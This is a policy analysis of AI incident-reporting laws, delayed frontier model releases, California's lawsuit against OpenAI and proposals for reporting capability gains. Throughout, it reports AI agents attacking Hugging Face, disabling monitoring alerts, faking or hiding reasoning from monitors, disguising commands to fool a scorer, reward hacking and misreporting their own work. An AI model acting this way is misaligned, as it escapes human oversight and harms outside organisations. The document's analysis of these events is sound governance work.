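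OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was unhappy with how well the model told users what work it had done. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and reports poorly on what it did. It would be harder for the company to hold back a model that worked well for customers but could help a stranger build a weapon. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading and while OpenAI was raising money. To judge whether the extra seven weeks fixed the fault, outsiders would need to compare both models' results on the tests that 6.1 failed.

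Public pressure didn't clearly come first in any of these cases, but it was present in all of them. The news about GPT-6.1 broke the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, and by then Altman had joined the calls for a slower pace. All five delays also followed the Hugging Face attack, and the same test results might have carried less weight in a year without such an attack.

OpenAI now lets an alignment evaluation block a model before employees start using it, according to the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lists the evaluation among its steps to secure internal development. The test comes well before any launch date, so it should be easier to fail a model at that point.

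### Doubts about models nobody has released

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

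The sources' main technical worries were that reward hacking could lead models to bypass safety limits and that the models were getting harder to monitor. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the monitors. If so, more testing time alone won't solve the problem, because testers could spend an extra month reading false explanations.

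Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article includes no answer from executives to the accusation about profits. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that the public should hear directly from the employees.

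More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story about secret projects, and both companies acknowledged a problem in their replies. But the sources are anonymous, and some who described the debate work outside the two companies. People who are alarmed are also more likely to call a reporter. It isn't clear how many employees hold each view or whether they include the people who run the safety tests.

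One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only narrower products built on them. This would remove the release date and much of the pressure on testers. But it would also remove the point at which outsiders usually get to test a model, while employees and other AI systems would still use the internal models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today reports that researchers have given the same warning about internal testing and use.

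### Evidence that never reaches anyone

A company rushing to meet a release deadline has less reason to look for safety problems and more reason to keep them quiet. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, describes four ways a firm can obstruct evidence about risk. It can influence what research is done and how, control who sees the results, influence how much people trust them, or avoid acknowledging the risk. These categories draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries, so they describe what AI companies could do and have incentives to do. The paper does not find that any AI company has done all four.

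Some documented practices at AI companies fit the first two types, though not always with bad intentions. Short testing windows limit what evaluators can discover, and OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to dates that excluded the earlier warnings. Other practices limit who sees the results. OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements discouraged ex-employees from speaking, and Transluce can't publish its findings on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Some of these limits protect real secrets, but readers of the published results still miss the information.

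OpenAI executives' reported response to the two employees who warned about poor monitoring may be an example of the fourth type. If the account is right, the executives gave release dates more weight than the warning, but that doesn't establish that they believed the warning and wanted to hide it.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest for the third type. A US federal court found in 2006 that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, including by casting doubt on science they knew to be sound. Nothing comparable has come to light about any frontier AI company. Several publish alarming results about their own models, and their chief executives talk openly about catastrophe. But the tobacco case depended on internal documents that took decades to emerge, so the lack of similar evidence about companies this young is only mildly reassuring.

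Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven kinds of remedy, including moving risk assessments outside the firm, limiting confidentiality protections and shielding people who report risks. Mandatory experiments, another of the seven, address deadlines most directly. If a developer had to run a particular test, a product manager couldn't skip it to release a week earlier. Somebody would still have to know which test to require, and a fixed list would do little to reveal a capability that nobody expected.

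## What the law requires developers to report

None of the four main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to alert a government as soon as its staff suspect that a model has gained a dangerous ability. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report incidents, but most types of incident count only if they have caused injury, death or enormous damage. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports, and in some cases it requires developers to tell regulators about powerful models that have harmed nobody.

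California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. New York's governor signed RAISE in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and Illinois had its own law by July 2026. The EU Act dates from 2024, and developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

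| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of such models, defined by revenue | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
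| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | A serious incident; separately, a model entering the systemic-risk category |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | Incidents: "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code. New models: two weeks |
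| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office, plus national authorities where appropriate |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | State enforcement; no private lawsuits | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
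| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Must a developer report a suspected gain that has harmed nobody? | No, though a later summary may mention it | No | No, though a later summary may mention it | Not on suspicion, but some gains require a notice or an updated report |

The Illinois date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the deadlines come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The New York penalties are those the governor announced when she signed the act.

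*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, calls New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. But according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could spend a month debating whether an event qualified and still report on time.

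An earlier version of RAISE came closer to requiring developers to report suspicions. According to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, the reporting period could start when a developer learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The duty also covered events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. New York then amended the act to align it more closely with California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

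California's penalty applies to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack counted

Days after the July attack by OpenAI's agents became public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested it against the definition that all three states share. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack.

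Most categories in the definition require serious harm. Stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it fits none of these categories.

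That leaves a category for models that deceive their developer. An incident qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour
- the manner in which it happened demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the deception condition was met. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and used stolen information, but they might have tried every available means without hiding anything. METR later found agents disguising some of their commands, which makes deception easier to argue. However, those agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

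The attack arguably meets the condition about evaluations. It began during a hacking test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. A looser reading would let developers exempt much misbehaviour because it began in a test.

The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model raise the potential consequences of its actions, and that an attack with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. One could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company is better evidence of danger than any test score. But the developer initially decides what is "material", and it has reasons to interpret the term narrowly.

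Their main objection is that the definition is circular. A developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or what the incident implies about future risk, without an investigation. Reports are meant to give the government that information, but the duty to report applies only once the developer has it. Even when the duty applies, California's reporting form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary reports on the attack contain far more information.

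In early October, OpenAI reported a later incident in which agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This fits the wording about subverting a developer's monitoring much better, but OpenAI could still argue that it didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

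OpenAI's August finding about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability fits none of the categories, because the model hadn't hurt anyone or deceived its developer. Under these definitions, OpenAI didn't have to report it.

The EU's code covers more kinds of incidents. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, and signatories must report even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the five-day rule, but most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype. The AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the EU market, so it isn't clear that the rule covered the prototype.

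### How a government might hear of a gain anyway

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois. If an assessment found that an unreleased model had become much better at hacking, the state could learn of it from the summary even if no incident had occurred.

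But the developer decides what its assessments cover, and three months is a long time if a model can already break into outside systems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting duties depend on a company's own risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has an incentive to skip the assessments or do them badly.

California also limits access to the summaries within its emergency office to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets state officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but it doesn't list the internal-use summaries among what they may share. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like this confusing, since the federal government would take the lead on a serious threat to national security.

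SB 53 could also make a company's promise to report capability gains legally binding, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Meta, for example, promises authorities "expedited" updates after unprecedentedly rapid gains. However, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also write a separate document for legal compliance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and leave its more ambitious promises out of that document.

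The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking this rule by failing to follow its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes the claim. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can't take the case to court itself.

The EU comes closest to requiring reports of capability gains. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model having "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can usually predict that figure, so regulators may hear about a model before its training ends. However,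 regulators learn from the notice only that a powerful model exists. It doesn't cover unexpected gains in specific abilities, such as designing pathogens.

Signatories to the code must also send the AI Office a report on each such model, normally before they release it in the EU. The report contains the results of safety tests and the company's case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a material change in the model's capabilities, or anything else, has seriously undermined that case. It must update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months.

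An update can therefore be due even when nobody has been harmed. But the company has a "reasonable" time to finish it and then five business days to share it, so regulators might learn in May about a gain that staff noticed in March. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including test results. The AI Office can request this documentation, but officials need some idea of what to look for to request the right document.

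### Insiders and audits

None of these laws requires separate red and blue teams, or prohibits an executive who wants to launch a model from also judging its risk. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a company could probably comply by publishing and following a policy that, like Anthropic's, does not promise to stop the employees best placed to change or transfer the weights.

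The EU code is more specific. Its security goal covers insider threats, and its measures include limiting how many people have access to unreleased weights and running background checks on anyone who could gain it. It also lists sandboxes as a way to make it harder for models to copy themselves out of the company. The Act requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue for different measures.

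Illinois also requires independent audits. The audit report must cover the developer's internal controls, its compliance and the auditors' conflicts of interest, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. An Illinois auditor would have to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which none of OpenAI's four outside assessors does. The state also receives only the redacted report, so officials may have to rely on the company's account of what a sensitive passage contained. New York's final law does not require such audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

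### Whistleblowers

An employee who suspects a dangerous gain in capability may have a legal right to report it, but these laws don't require them to. SB 53's special protection covers only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include a safety evaluator, but probably not an engineer who invents a new training method, even though the engineer may be the first to see what it does. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but a surprising test score usually isn't one.

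A protected employee can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but doesn't have to be right. No contract or company policy, including a confidentiality agreement, may prevent these reports. An employee who told a journalist or an outside researcher the same thing would have no protection under this section of the law.

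Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The developer must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, but it can leave out any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

If a dismissed employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could matter in a case like that of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn. SB 53 wouldn't protect their conversations with an outside researcher, but it might protect warnings to their managers about models that nobody could monitor, if the danger was specific and substantial enough.

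Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns, but New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final version of its act. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former employees and contractors if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. It also lifts confidentiality duties when necessary to reveal a breach. Again, the directive does not cover reports of a capability gain that breaks no rule.

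### Federal rules, past and proposed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, came much closer to capability reporting. It applied above the 10²⁶ threshold, which Illinois's bill mirrors, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests for dangerous abilities. They therefore had to report an alarming test result even if the model had harmed nobody. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it.

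Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has drafted a bill that would require developers to notify the Commerce Department of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. Commerce would then tell Congress about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill would cover dangerous capabilities before they hurt anyone, which no state law does. *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, a short summary from the software-training vendor Collab365 Spaces, describes the bill as a draft with no penalties. It doesn't say whether the seven days would start with a suspicion or a confirmed result, which would determine how useful the warning was.

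On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls it nonbinding, and Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes it as a self-regulatory framework. A competent auditor could well learn about a capability gain, but if the company ignored the auditor, the accord would give the government no legal power to respond.

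### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials have pursued OpenAI mostly through investigations and older laws. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general asked the company for all records of earlier intrusions by its agents and of notes agents had left for future versions of themselves (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that Republican attorneys general also demanded that no employee be punished for protected whistleblowing. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena soon afterwards.

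On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance. Both claims are much broader than SB 53's reporting rule, so the state doesn't have to show that any incident met the strict definition of a critical safety incident.

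The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the July attack that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Attorney General Rob Bonta later called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office referred to "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But the company reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out, and some may have been trivial.

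Even so, NPR reports that the figure exceeds what OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The company gave it to an office that was already investigating, and the state complains that it still doesn't know what most of the incidents were. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

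OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI has disclosed more about the Hugging Face attack than any reporting law required, but those disclosures don't address the complaint about the other incidents.

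California wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. The court order could matter more than the money, since a judge might require monitoring or reporting that no statute does. Four advocacy groups had already filed a separate suit under the same competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). When California filed its suit, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

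## Proposals for mandatory reporting of capability gains

State laws on frontier AI mostly require a report only after a model has hurt people or done enormous damage. Since 2023, researchers have designed several systems for reporting a dangerous ability earlier, and in 2026 members of Congress put parts of the idea into bills. The designs differ mainly in who receives the report and how much work stops when it arrives.

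### A clearing house for warnings

People who find a flaw in widely used software often tell the manufacturer privately so that it can repair the flaw before criminals learn about it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar process for AI, refined through interviews with 66 experts. The paper uses "dual-use capabilities" to mean abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, though many could also help defenders.

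The process starts when a *finder* discovers evidence of such an ability. The finder could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder tells the developer and a *coordinator*, preferably a federal office that collects all such reports. The coordinator assesses the type of danger and its urgency, then passes the report to *defenders* who can act on it. These include government agencies, AI companies, and other firms such as those that make DNA to order. The defenders confirm the finding and prepare for it before the public and anyone who might misuse the ability learn that it exists.

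O'Brien and colleagues suggest a lead agency for each kind of danger: the health department for biological weapons, the cybersecurity agency CISA for hacking, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. No existing agency is an obvious choice for a model that can act and spread on its own, so the coordinator would handle that itself. The president and the National Security Council would hear about any threat that could kill hundreds of people.

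In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. The developer tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

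OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 partly resembled this process, except that the company made its conclusion public about a day after reaching it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the process works only if potential attackers either don't know about the ability or can't get hold of a model that has it. OpenAI gave up secrecy and relied on keeping the model out of attackers' hands. Outsiders could use the announcement to hold the company to its promises, but hostile states could also learn from it what was worth stealing.

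In a second scenario, academic researchers get a biological design tool to produce plausible new viruses. If the law obliges the company to report, the researchers can tell the company. If it doesn't, and the company stays silent, they can go to the coordinator through a protected whistleblowing channel. A warning would then reach the government even if the company disagreed about how serious the finding was.

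O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They say the law should set a reporting deadline but don't propose one. Their precedents are a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour. Both cover incidents, which are easier to date than a gradual gain in ability.

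There are more finders now than in 2024, including outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is still no federal coordinator of this kind. The Commerce Department's bureau for export controls received some test results until President Trump revoked the executive order that required them. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which was one of the paper's candidates for coordinator. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, was still urging the White House to give agencies clear roles in AI policy. It wanted CAISI to be the central source of expertise, with other agencies managing biological, cyber and financial risks. This is close to the 2024 design, but IFP's version of CAISI would do much more than sort reports, so its proposed budget is at least $84 million a year.

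### Reports by calendar, compute and capability

A national coordinator can act only on information that leaves the company. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how a warning gets from technical staff to people with authority. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She takes no position on whether it should. Much of her design could also work inside a company.

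Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor or a model showed an ability on a predefined list. For the compute trigger, she cites earlier company policies that called for tests at every twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind) increase. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer use these thresholds.

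Such a trigger fires more often when progress is faster. For example, if a developer's effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, the number of reports that year is the logarithm of 15 divided by the logarithm of the trigger. The last column assumes that progress then becomes twice as fast, or 225-fold growth in a year.

| Report due at every | Reports a year at 15-fold growth | Average gap | Reports a year at 225-fold growth |
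|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold increase | 3.9 | About 3 months | 7.8 |
| Fourfold increase | 2.0 | About 6 months | 3.9 |
| Sixfold increase | 1.5 | About 8 months | 3.0 |

At 15-fold annual growth, the twofold compute trigger produces about as many reports as a quarterly schedule, so having both adds little. But if progress speeds up, perhaps because AI does more of the research, the compute trigger produces reports more often than quarterly. The quarterly schedule is still useful as a minimum when growth is slow or hard to measure.

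The compute trigger also depends on someone counting compute correctly. If the inventors of a secret training method don't disclose it to the people keeping count, no report will be required.

The list of abilities is meant to catch sudden gains. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to specify exactly which abilities staff must report and which tests would detect them, and she found no company framework or government standard that did this well enough. She also wants the reporting threshold set well below the threshold for a pause. For example, a project might require a report when a model completes half the steps of a network attack unaided, and a pause when it completes them all. Staff would have less reason to hesitate over a report if it didn't automatically stop their colleagues' work, and leaders would have time to prepare before deciding whether to pause.

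Reports would go to the project's board, designated officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team, and a separate risk-monitoring team. With that many recipients, any one manager would find it hard to suppress a report.

Urgent reports need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse's precedent is CRITIC (Critical Information Communications), a system dating from 1959 that carries warnings of national security threats to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified CIA report she cites, the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour in its first year. In 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. The agency sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department runs exercises that aim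 to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes.

CRITIC sped up messages that somebody had already judged urgent. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff saw agents using an internal service to exchange messages but didn't treat this as an emergency, so a faster channel alone would probably have made little difference. Letting anyone file a report might have helped more, because staff who saw the behaviour wouldn't have had to persuade a manager first. Regular drills, which OpenAI and Anthropic now emphasise less, could also teach staff what to report.

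Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel for staff who think the project is taking too much risk. She wants a channel that has to resolve disagreements, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions", whereas the channels at some government agencies only make sure leaders hear about them. At the commission, a three-person panel reviews the complaint. Its members should have relevant expertise and, ideally, come from outside the employee's chain of command. An employee who thinks the panel has not dealt with the concern can appeal.

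In the AGI project, internal auditors might sit on the panel, and a surrogate could present the case so that the employee stays anonymous. Anonymity may be difficult to preserve in a small team, where a technical argument can reveal who wrote it. But the duty to reach a decision would fill a gap. Anthropic, for instance, promises to investigate reports of broken rules, but people can disagree about how dangerous a model is even when no one has broken a rule.

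She would go further in an emergency and let even junior technical staff halt a training run. They might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Workers on a Toyota production line have a similar power, since any of them can pull a cord to stop the line. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power and suggests that staff could instead request a pause and get a rapid review.

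### When one finding stops several companies

Unlike a single government project, a company has domestic rivals that may overtake it if it reports a danger and stops work. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed addressing this with a scheme in which one developer's finding would oblige the others to stop too.

Frontier developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model had a sufficiently dangerous one, its developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, and hold back related research. The other developers would then receive a warning and pause work on their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer would investigate the ability and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the models met agreed safety standards, which might be stricter than the standard for stopping.

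Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or the law. They think the shared auditor best balances benefit and realism, but that the law should eventually require pauses. None of the four was in force in August 2026. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, no rival had to stop or check whether its own models had the same abilities.

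The scheme also leaves open its two hardest definitions, which are how dangerous an ability must be and which models count as similar. Developers could easily exploit vague definitions because a pause costs their competitors money. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to protect its lead, or one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett reply that open testing methods and whistleblowers would make this risky, since several teams would have to take part in the deception. They also warn that developers could keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, so that capabilities leap when it ends.

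Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. The EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they aren't antitrust experts, suggest that each company make its own promise to pause without discussing it with the others. An auditor or regulator could pass on the warnings, so rivals wouldn't need to talk to each other or exchange commercially sensitive details.

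In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could usually share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, which is a partial precedent for allowing AI companies to share news of capability gains. O'Brien and colleagues would like a limited safe harbour of this kind for AI, but point out that news of a capability may be more commercially sensitive. A company that hears what a rival's model can do learns that the capability is achievable. Reporting to a government coordinator avoids most of this problem, because competitors don't have to receive the report. A joint agreement to stop work would be much harder to defend under current antitrust law.

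### Automated research and the bills in Congress

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP responded with 23 recommendations. The first is that companies publish much more about how far AI is taking over their research, including how often people review the AI's work, how much better internal models are than public ones, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed.

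Figures like these could reveal a gain that no single test would show. Several experts who spoke to O'Brien and colleagues worried that a system built to detect sudden jumps would miss small improvements that add up over time. Regular trend data would address that, as would the fixed reporting intervals in Hastings-Woodhouse's design.

IFP doesn't think Congress should make companies publish the trend data, though. It wants legal mandates to cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections, and documents that describe how a model should behave. For other information, including the trend data, it hopes employees and industry bodies can revive an older norm of openness, noting that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020.

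This is the weakest part of IFP's plan. A company that has nearly automated its research has the most to report and the strongest commercial reason to keep quiet. Companies that do publish would give information to rivals that don't, yet under IFP's own criteria, policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A mandatory confidential report to the government would meet that criterion better, and IFP accepts that some particularly sensitive information should go only to the government.

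Of the federal bills that IFP discusses, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to requiring breakthrough reports. It would cover models used only internally, including one that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) probably describes the same bill, introduced on 25 June, which would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. The word "demonstrated" leaves room for delay, as similar wording does in Amazon's framework. "Unprompted" might also exclude a model that speeds up research only when asked, which is how most employees would use it.

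The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require companies to submit periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Much as in California, the government would learn of a suspected capability gain only if it appeared in one of the summaries. But the bill would give the government more power to respond. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

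Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. The office of his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The states might therefore be unable to add a duty to report capability gains later, so it matters a good deal whether the federal version adds one.

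On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader plan. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents it as a set of principles for future laws and executive action. Developers would have to disclose material safety risks and report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards or loss of control over agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. An alarming test result might count as a material risk, depending on how Congress defined the term. Cantwell also wants a secure line to China for urgent warnings about serious AI incidents, modelled on the Cold War "red phone".

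### How many reports would be true

Both supporters and critics of mandatory reporting worry about vague reporting triggers. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said independently that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too loose. When it is unclear what must be reported, a company may report everything to avoid a penalty for silence, or report nothing because it isn't sure the law protects its report.

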